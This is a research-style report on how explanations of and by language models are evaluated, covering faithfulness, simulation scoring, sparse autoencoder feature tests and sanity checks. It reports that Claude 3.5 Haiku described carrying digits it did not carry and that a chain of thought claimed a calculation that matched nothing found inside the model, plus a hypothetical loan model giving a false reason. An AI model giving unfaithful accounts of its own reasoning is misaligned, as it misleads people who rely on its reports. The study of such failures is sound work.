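# How explanations of language models, and explanations by language models, are evaluated

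## What is explained, who explains it, and what a good explanation is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or word fragment at a time. Its developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the continuations are good, rather than writing the rules themselves. Even they cannot readily follow the computation the finished model uses to answer questions. An explanation of a language model puts some of that computation into terms a person can understand, such as why the model gave a particular answer or what one part of it does. Language models can also write explanations, and researchers now use them for that on a large scale. Evaluating an explanation means measuring how good it is, which is hard partly because people want different things from explanations and partly because there is usually no known correct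 explanation to compare it with.

*Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) defines "LLM interpretation" as extracting relevant knowledge from a language model about relationships that the model has learned or that some data contain. This covers both interpreting a language model and using one to generate explanations, for instance of a table of patient records. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) restates the second task as producing explanations for individual outputs, which excludes explaining the patient records. In this report, the *target* is the thing someone wants explained, and the *explainer* is the method or language model that produces the explanation.

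### The parts of a language model

Text enters a model as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokens pass through a stack of *layers*, and at each layer the model computes a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. Some layers move information from one token's position to another's. Others work within a single position, using many small components called *neurons*. Each neuron outputs one number, which is high for some texts and low for others.

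It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one idea. Most do not: a single neuron may respond to several things that have nothing to do with each other, apparently because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

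Each d is a fixed direction, called a *feature*, and each f is the strength of that feature on the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any given token, so a reader has only a few features to interpret. The sum never matches the activation exactly. A *unit* is a neuron or feature with its own description.

*Chain of thought* is ordinary text in which the model writes out reasoning step by step before giving its answer. The model has these steps as input when it answers, but the answer does not have to depend on them.

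### Four cases

The two tasks that Singh and colleagues join under one name yield four cases in practice.

Some explainers do not use language. Token attribution scores how much each input token mattered, for example by deleting the token and measuring how much the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a model that checks a claim about where the Rodney King riots took place; the highlighted tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A *circuit* maps the intermediate steps between input and output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

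A language model can also describe another model's parts. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write a short description of what each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons responds to.

A model can also explain its own answer, which is called a *self-explanation*. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. A chain of thought is also a self-explanation when people read it as the reason for the answer.

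Finally, a language model can explain a dataset or another kind of model. Singh and colleagues describe work in which a language model explains generalized additive models, simple statistical models whose prediction is a sum of curves, one for each variable. The language model receives each curve as a series of numbers and describes its patterns, pointing out the surprising ones. They also describe MaNtLE, a system that uses a classifier's predictions to write an explanation of the classifier's rationale.

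### What people ask of an explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that many earlier authors had conflated. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find it. The other two qualities come from an older paper on machine learning in general, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). *Simulatability* is how well a person or a second language model (a *judge model*) can predict the model's output from an input and the explanation. *Usefulness* is whether the explanation improves results on the task people actually have, such as finding errors or reducing discrimination.

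A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. A bank screens loan applications with a language model that has learned from past decisions to refuse everyone from certain postcodes and uses no other information. A refused applicant asks why, hoping to do better next time.

The model writes that the loan was refused because the applicant's debts are too high for their income. This explanation is plausible but false. It also predicts other decisions badly, since many indebted people from other postcodes got their loans, and it doesn't help the applicant, who would be refused again after paying off the debts.

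Now suppose an engineer gives the applicant the complete list of internal numbers through which the postcode led to the refusal. The list is completely faithful, but the applicant cannot judge it, use it to predict the next decision, or act on it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that real explanations can also track a model's decision process and still be too technical to support any decision.

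Suppose next that the branch serving those postcodes numbers its files from 5000 upwards. The explanation "The model refuses file numbers above 5000" then predicts every decision correctly. But it sounds absurd, and a new file number would not get the applicant a loan, because the model doesn't use the number. Doshi-Velez and Kim's second exercise would expose this error by giving people the input, the output and the explanation, and asking what would have to change for the decision to change.

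An explanation can be useful even if it gives no believable reason, no true reason, and no way to predict the model's next decision. For example, a loan officer has to catch mistaken refusals, and the screen shows random words from the application beside sound refusals and random punctuation marks beside mistaken ones. The officer soon learns to reopen the files with punctuation and catches more mistakes. This example is adapted from Jacovi and Goldberg, whose version relies partly on plausibility because the nicer-looking words persuade the user to trust the correct outputs.

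Jacovi and Goldberg list prediction from an explanation among the existing tests of faithfulness, and they point out that such tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. The bank example violates that assumption. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave simulatability out of their discussion because they take it to be rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. The bank example is a reason to treat simulatability separately, since a reader can predict perfectly from a false account as long as the file numbers and postcodes correspond.

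Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it is always possible to find an input on which it doesn't match the model's behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful by counterexample, and call instead for ways to determine when a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. They warn most strongly against explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might mistake such an explanation for the real reasoning behind a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

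### What could count as the right answer

The bank story gives the real reason for the decision, but real models don't come with one. Sun's thesis argues that evaluation is difficult because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so each test of faithfulness measures a substitute that rests on its own assumptions, and these substitutes can give conflicting results. Explanations from different methods can also conflict. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied four attribution methods to one diabetes prediction by a neural network. According to SHAP, the patient's body mass index counted against the diagnosis, but according to Integrated Gradients, it counted in favor.

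Asking people whether an explanation matches what the model did does not help much. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People can supply their own idea of a good reason, but a test built on that rewards explanations for resembling human reasoning even where the model did something else. Rawal and colleagues find this fault in evaluations of explanations for image classifiers, which often give credit for highlighting the "correct" region of a picture whether or not the model used it.

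The word "right" is also ambiguous. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the outcome in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. If the model has picked up a spurious pattern, a faithful explanation has to report it.

How much anyone can observe differs a good deal among the four cases.

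For token attributions and circuits, a correct explanation identifies the inputs and internal steps that actually produced the output. A researcher with access to the model can record every activation, change any of them and run the model again, though outsiders cannot do this with most commercial models. But nobody has an authoritative summary of the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the step through Texas was real. They also found a shortcut operating alongside that step, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

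Descriptions of units are the easiest explanations to check, because a neuron's activation on any text can be measured directly. OpenAI's team scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations. But a neuron may have no short, correct description. Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, and a little over 1,000 neurons had one that reached 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Knowing when a neuron activates also doesn't establish what it does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which might be signaling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences.

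A self-explanation is correct if it describes the process inside the model that produced the reply, but for nearly all replies nobody has seen that process. The sum is an exception. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had estimated the rough size of the total along one path, worked out the last digit along another, and combined the two, without carrying a 1. They interpret this to mean that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Not every self-explanation fails in this way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a chain of thought that worked out the square root of 0.64 matched intermediate steps inside the model, while one that claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number matched no calculation that the researchers could find. In all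 these examples, though, the researchers compared the model's explanation with another explanation, produced by a method that can itself miss some of what happens inside the model.

Explanations of data are easier to check, within limits. A description of a pattern implies something about records the explainer has not seen, so it can be checked against them. Descriptions of a generalized additive model are even easier to check, because the model consists of its curves and a reader can compare the description with them. "Right" is still ambiguous, since a description may fit every curve and be wrong about the patients. Singh and colleagues also note that language models spot surprising features of the curves largely from prior knowledge of the subject, so some of what they write may come from their training and not from the curves.

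### Which evaluations to trust

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of explanations into three kinds by how close they come to real use. In the closest, people use the explanations in their real jobs, as when doctors make diagnoses. In a less expensive kind, lay people do a simplified task. The least expensive kind involves no people and uses a formal proxy for an explanation's quality. They think this kind is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

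Singh and colleagues gave a similar ranking in early 2024. They put first studies of whether an explanation improves a desired outcome when people use it in a real setting. They call simply collecting people's judgments of explanations "not particularly useful", because people may like an explanation that changes nothing in practice. Automated metrics are desirable because they make evaluation easier and let it scale, especially for work on model internals. Language models can serve as judges, but with great care, because a model may favor its own writing. It is safer to give the model a structured task, such as predicting a neuron's behavior from a description of it, than to ask for a grade. Singh and colleagues also count the ability to improve a model using an explanation as strong evidence that the explanation is useful, though this test doesn't cover uses in which people work with explanations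 directly.

Proposals to judge explanations by their use have since become more demanding. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that explanations should be tested by the decisions they make possible. They also want them compared with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the prompt or training the model further, which often steer a model's behavior better than interpretability methods do. They accept that some research should be driven by curiosity alone, because nobody can tell yet which techniques will prove useful.

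They also hold that success in practice is evidence that a finding reflects genuine model behavior. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree about one important kind of success. In their view, when people do better at a task with explanations, this shows only that plausible explanations tend to accompany correct outputs. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses. An engineer working from a false account would have trouble altering one component and getting exactly the predicted change with everything else intact. But a loan officer can do well even if some explanations are random punctuation, as long as the plausible ones tend to accompany correct outputs.

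Studies of real use are also too slow and expensive to run for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Only automated scoring can cover the descriptions of all the units in a model.

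## Predicting a unit's activations from its description

Someone who has read only a correct description of a neuron should be able to predict where in a new text the neuron will activate. OpenAI turned this idea into an automatic test in its 2023 work on GPT-2, and most later tests of unit descriptions are variations on it.

### Simulation scoring

The researchers ran 60,000 random excerpts, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token. For each neuron they took the five excerpts with the highest activations and showed them to GPT-4, along with the neuron's activation on every token. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron seemed to respond to. Then GPT-4 took a second role, as the judge model. It received the description and some excerpts without the activations, and predicted the neuron's activation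 on every token. The *simulation score* is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² ]

Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are the averages. OpenAI's released code pools the tokens of all the excerpts, as Chen notes in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026). A score of 1 means the predictions increase perfectly linearly with the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship. Multiplying every prediction by ten leaves r unchanged, so the judge has to predict the pattern of the activations but not their scale.

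Suppose a neuron activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't". On the five words "Stop, don't stop me now", counting each as one token, its activations are 0, 0, 8, 2, 0. A judge that reads the description "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Both sets of values average 2, and the formula gives 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97. Missing the weak activation on "me" lowers the score only slightly. If the description is only "the word 'stop'", the judge predicts 10, 0, 10, 0, 0, and the score drops to 40 / √(48 × 120), or about 0.53.

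The vague description did worse only because the text contained a "stop" that the neuron ignores. On "Please don't stop me now", both descriptions lead to the same predictions and score 0.97. The research group EleutherAI criticized simulation scoring on these grounds in a July 2024 blog post. Simulation scoring usually tests a description mostly on texts that activate the unit, so a description that is too broad can still score well.

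Even so, the 1,000 or so GPT-2 neurons whose descriptions reached 0.8 are about 0.3% of the total, and OpenAI considered most of them not very interesting. Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for the project, later put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by its "most generous measure", in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Descriptions of neurons in larger models scored worse, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Stronger explainer models produced higher-scoring descriptions, though human-written descriptions still beat GPT-4's. Scores also improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them.

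A low score can mean that GPT-4 wrote a bad description, made bad predictions from a good one, or had no good short description to find. A high score is also weak evidence that a description is accurate. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated the same descriptions as literal claims that a neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

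### Cheaper tests

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, and having a judge predict a number for every token in many texts takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, also thought it was the wrong task for such features. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so the main thing to predict is whether it is active at all. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that should separate texts on which the feature is active from texts on which it isn't, and they test this in four ways.

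In *detection*, the judge reads the description and a handful of short texts, and says whether each text fits the description. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are marked, and the judge says whether the marked tokens are the ones described. The feature is active on the marked tokens in the correct items and inactive on them in the others.

*Surprisal* scoring measures how much more probable a text is, according to a language model, when it follows the description than when it follows the stock phrase "Various unrelated sentences". It requires no answers from the judge. A good description should raise the probability of active texts more than that of inactive ones. *Embedding* scoring uses a small model to turn the description and the texts into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar, and checks whether the description's list is closer to those of the active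 texts. For both methods, the score is the probability that a randomly chosen active text ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one.

The usual score for yes-or-no answers is *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active items answered "yes" + share of inactive items answered "no")

Ordinary accuracy can mislead when a test has more items of one kind than the other. EleutherAI's early detection tests had 50 active texts and 20 inactive ones for each feature, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would have been 50%, the same as guessing. On one large dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues report median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, using equal numbers of active and inactive texts. With a typical description, the judge did well above chance but still got about a quarter of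 the items wrong.

The table gives the costs that Paulo and colleagues estimate for 100 texts per feature. The costs assume a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge for every test except embedding, which uses its own small model. The last two columns are rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests order the same descriptions. The comparison with simulation covers 800 descriptions, and the comparison with human raters covers 81, which they scored from 1 ("not related to the text") to 4 ("describes the activation of the tokens").

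| Test | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The lower price for simulation requires a shortcut that uses token probabilities, which the providers of the leading closed models did not offer. Fuzzing resembles simulation because, for a feature that is almost always at zero, predicting activations mostly means finding the tokens where it is not zero. Fuzzing's lead with the human raters may have a similar cause, since the top of their rating scale also concerned tokens.

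Different tests can give the same description very different scores. The description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the judge only had to tell marked links from other marked text, but 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to work out which part of the link mattered. Another description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It was right about the kind of word but too vague about the sentences in which the feature responds to it. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test for this reason.

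Inactive texts chosen at random also make the tests easy. For a feature that activates on one position in American football, the description "sports" is enough to separate the active texts from random web pages. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the inactive texts from similar features instead, and they cite work in which many existing descriptions could not be used to tell such features apart. Chen found that, because of how the items are built, simple rules that ignore the description can score highly on some public test sets.

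### Comparing dictionaries

People who design sparse autoencoders also average these scores over many descriptions to test whether a new design produces features that are easier to understand. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of tests for this and applies it to more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes an interpretability test that is a form of detection. For each feature, the test collects 29 windows of 21 tokens: 12 around the feature's highest activations, 7 sampled so that stronger activations are more likely to appear, and 10 chosen at random. A language model is given 15 of the windows, with the active tokens in brackets, and writes a description of the feature. It is then given the description and the other 14 windows, without brackets, and lists the ones where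 it predicts the feature is active. The feature's score is the share of these 14 windows that the model classifies correctly.

Comparing dictionaries is a safer use of these scores than judging any one description, because every dictionary gets the same explainer and judge, whose weaknesses should partly cancel out. But the differences tend to be small, and Karvonen and colleagues say that automated interpretability scores often distinguish poorly between designs. Their benchmark has seven other measures, including how well a dictionary keeps separate concepts in separate features, and dictionaries that did slightly worse on the traditional measures sometimes did much better on these.

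### Several ways for a description to fail

A single number also doesn't show what is wrong with a description. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with four numbers, three of which concern when the unit activates.

To measure *clarity*, researchers have a language model write texts that fit the description, then compare the unit's activations on these texts with its activations on ordinary text. Clarity is |2P − 1|, where P is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the unit more than the ordinary one. It is 0 when the activations don't distinguish the two kinds of text and 1 when they separate them completely. *Responsiveness* uses the same formula on existing texts. A judge rates whether each text expresses the described concept, the researchers drop the doubtful ones, and they check whether the texts with the concept activate the unit more than those without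 it.

*Purity* measures whether the unit also activates on texts that don't express the concept. The researchers rank the rated texts by activation. For each text that expresses the concept, they calculate the share of texts up to and including it that do, then average these shares. If only the first, second and fourth texts express the concept, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and purity is 0.92. Puri and colleagues call their fourth measure *faithfulness*, meaning whether changing the unit's activation makes the model write more about the concept. This is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

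One unit responded to "under someone's belt" but was described only as "belt". Clarity was low because texts written from that description did not activate the unit, but the other two scores were high because the description was nearly right. Adding context would fix it. A second unit reacted strongly to the word "each" and also to many unrelated words, which lowered both clarity and purity. It needs either a longer description that covers the other words or an acknowledgement that no short description fits.

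Puri and colleagues then looked at existing descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, written by an explainer trained on descriptions chosen for high simulation scores. Descriptions of the tenth of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness than those in the whole sample, and they were worse on purity. This fits EleutherAI's complaint about broad descriptions and suggests that choosing descriptions by simulation score can make them worse in ways the score doesn't measure.

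### The texts the explainer sees

Most of these pipelines begin by showing the explainer the texts on which the unit is most active. These are the clearest examples but a small and unusual part of what the unit responds to. When Paulo and colleagues used top examples for one feature, the description was about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. With examples from the whole range of activations, the description also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. The weaker activations apparently had as much to do with spelling as with meaning.

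Sampling from the whole range can also make a description worse. Another feature's top examples were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the description written from them scored 0.89 on detection. Given a random sample, the explainer missed this pattern and wrote a description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, though, the wider samples gave better results. Descriptions from top examples were better at rejecting inactive texts, but they missed more of the active ones as activations got weaker. A test that uses only top activations can't detect this problem, because it checks the description against the same kind of text it was written from.

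A unit may also respond strongly to something rare, which a sample will probably miss unless the collection of text is very large or happens to be about that subject. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, and 15% of the features in a large dictionary never activated. With a collection closer to the dictionary's original training data, only 1% never activated. The features that did activate scored similarly with both collections, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76.

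Similar scores don't guarantee similar descriptions, though. An explainer would probably describe the buffer feature as being about solutions that resist changes in acidity if given chemistry papers, and about Buffy if given posts from a television forum. Each description could score well on more text from the same source. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this result among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons.

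### Agents that revise descriptions

An explainer can write its own test texts instead of relying only on those it is given. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system in which a language model tests and revises its own descriptions. For each candidate description, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the target model, and computes seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. It then looks at the weakest measures and proposes a new description. One feature was first described as "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent then found that the feature responded to informal French, and all four revisions mentioned this.

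Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the revising, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because up to four revisions competed against one original. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The ranking also used the same measures that guided the revisions. The French example is more persuasive, because the original ranked last of the five and its fault is easy to see. The matched controls improve on random text because they can expose a description that is too broad, though they can't reveal a trigger that the agent never tries.

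### The argument that neurons are interpretable after all

Low scores like those of 2023 helped persuade many researchers that neurons were the wrong thing to describe. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the problem lay mostly in the tools and the older models. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these poles have one main function.

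The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), supports this partly with descriptions that research agents wrote after running experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, a judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A language model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

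The third result is harder to get with a vague description. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and the researchers measured how much of that damage a judge could undo by supplying the activations it predicted from the description. For strong activations, the judge undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. An error lowers this score more on tokens where the neuron matters, whereas Pearson's r doesn't account for the neuron's effect on the model. The 95% result comes from the easiest comparison, where a description that gave only the general subject could do well.

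Tigges and colleagues deliberately focus on strong activations. They found that setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so they think the remaining activations are the ones that need explaining. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about top examples, provided that weak activations matter as little in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, though these made up a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

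The model that Goodfire described is also a *mixture of experts*, which divides its neurons into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, found that neurons in such models respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary models. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for both types of model.

Earlier comparisons between neurons and features used different models and tests, and their results were mixed. Paulo and colleagues found that features scored significantly higher than neurons, even after they kept only each token's most active neurons. But Puri and colleagues found features harder to describe than neurons, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's computation as features do. Better explainers have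 probably also raised neurons' scores since 2023, so Goodfire's high figures don't by themselves show that neurons are better units than features.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used. Because one purpose of interpretability is to predict how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried, the blogger proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. OpenAI had warned in 2023 that even a high-scoring description records a correlation, so it could fail badly on texts unlike the ones tested.

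### When a unit activates and what it does

Some units are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. EleutherAI found a feature that activated on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern, but that made the model more likely to write "her" or "she" next. Paulo and colleagues found another that made the model write words related to reputation. The description based on its activating texts scored 0.6 on detection, which would normally mark the feature as poorly understood.

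A description can also predict a unit's activations correctly but omit its effect on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap studied a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John", both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John". A high score would mean that the description predicts when the neuron activates on texts like those in the test. Researchers have to look at the neuron's output, or change its activation and see what the model writes, to find out that it contributes "John".

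## Checks on activation-prediction scores

A description can score highly for reasons unrelated to the property the score is meant to measure. Researchers check for this by removing that property and rerunning the test. If the score stays high, something else must be producing it.

In interpretability, this kind of check goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018), which replaced a model's weights with random numbers. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affected the model's output, could still look plausible afterwards. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) names such results after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted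 the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many places and did not correct for the number of tests.

### Removing the trained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders. They compared trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. The first had the model's initial weights, from before training. The second replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that part of the model. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. The researchers trained separate sparse autoencoders on each version's activations. A 70-billion-parameter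 Llama model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and judged the descriptions by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens.

On the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, and detection gave similar results. But fuzzing scores fell close to chance on a fourth version, which kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so that even a common word had no consistent representation.

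A random network still responds to the same word in much the same way each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature for that word. One feature of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model activated on "papers" in its top examples and was described as being about that word. The description is correct, even though the network has learned nothing. Fuzzing scores may therefore be accurate for an untrained model, but a high average score is not evidence that the features reflect something the model learned.

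A simple additional measurement did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. H is 0 for a feature that activates on a single token and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. H increased in later layers of trained models but tended to stay lower in random models. Only the trained model had features that both responded to many different tokens and had high-scoring descriptions.

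The gap in fuzzing scores between trained and random models was also wider for the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scores differed clearly between trained and random one-layer models. When they trained a sparse autoencoder on one million tokens instead of one billion, scores fell steeply in later layers. The scores can therefore help detect a badly trained sparse autoencoder, even when they don't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

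### Removing the learned features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed one part at random values and trained the other. They also tried a milder restriction, in which the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

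Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They report that the restricted versions matched fully trained ones on three tests:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: GPT-4o-mini predicts from a description which texts activate the feature | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing: a single feature classifies texts, for example by sentiment | 0.69 | 0.72 |
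| Causal editing: swapping features changes one fact, such as Paris's country, and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restrictions were less severe than they look from these numbers. On causal editing, only the mild version scored about as well as full training. Fixing the directions completely gave 0.57 to 0.62, and fixing the encoder gave about 0.63. The mild version also leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B, where an activation has 2,304 numbers, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

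The interpretability comparison has a further problem because the test concerns when a feature activates. That depends on the encoder, which can still learn under both restrictions on the decoder. Fixing the encoder is more relevant, and it lowered the scores. Only about 30% of those features scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. The sparse probing result is harder to dismiss because, in one comparison, the trained dictionary and the one with fixed directions both scored 0.70, and the one with a fixed encoder still reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary of tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

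Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test on artificial activations, so they knew the true features in advance. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding about 20 features from a set of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four designs of sparse autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three found only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%, and it found 99.9% when all features were equally common. The researchers attribute TopK's better results to its strict limit on the number of active features, which leaves fewer alternative ways to rebuild an activation. The test didn't involve descriptions, but it shows that a sparse autoencoder can explain most of the variance in activations with mostly wrong features.

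### Removing the explanation

Chen asked how well a rule could do on fuzzing without any description. The items came from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features, their descriptions and the results of past tests. A typical run for GPT-2 small has 20 short windows of text where the feature is active and 5 where it is not. The code has to mark some tokens in each window.

In an active window, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the window's highest. An inactive window has no activations, so the code marks random tokens instead. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens per active window, rounded up. That average includes tokens below the 30% cutoff, so inactive windows usually get more marks. On the GPT-2 runs, inactive windows had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for active windows.

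Chen's explanation-free rule answers "no" when an item has exactly the number of marks that the code gives to inactive windows, and "yes" otherwise. In one stored run, for feature 24047, every active window has one mark and every inactive window has two. The code chose two by rounding up the average number of active tokens in the active windows, so that average must have been more than one. Answering "yes" to one mark and "no" to two gets all 25 items right, whatever the feature is about.

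Over 500 features and 1,001 runs, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same items using the descriptions. The rule uses the number of marks in the inactive windows, which Chen supplies. A version without that number classifies a window as inactive if it has the largest number of marks in the run. This version scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On Gemma 2 2B, with only 27 runs, Chen could not establish whether it was better than the language models.

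In simulation data, a token's position can also help predict its activation. In 91% of Neuronpedia's active windows for these GPT-2 features, the highest activation is on the ninth of 17 tokens. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the others gives an average correlation of 0.73.

OpenAI's test sets mix excerpts that strongly activate a neuron with random ones, so a judge can gain credit just by telling the two kinds apart. Chen separates this credit from the rest of the simulation score:

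r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

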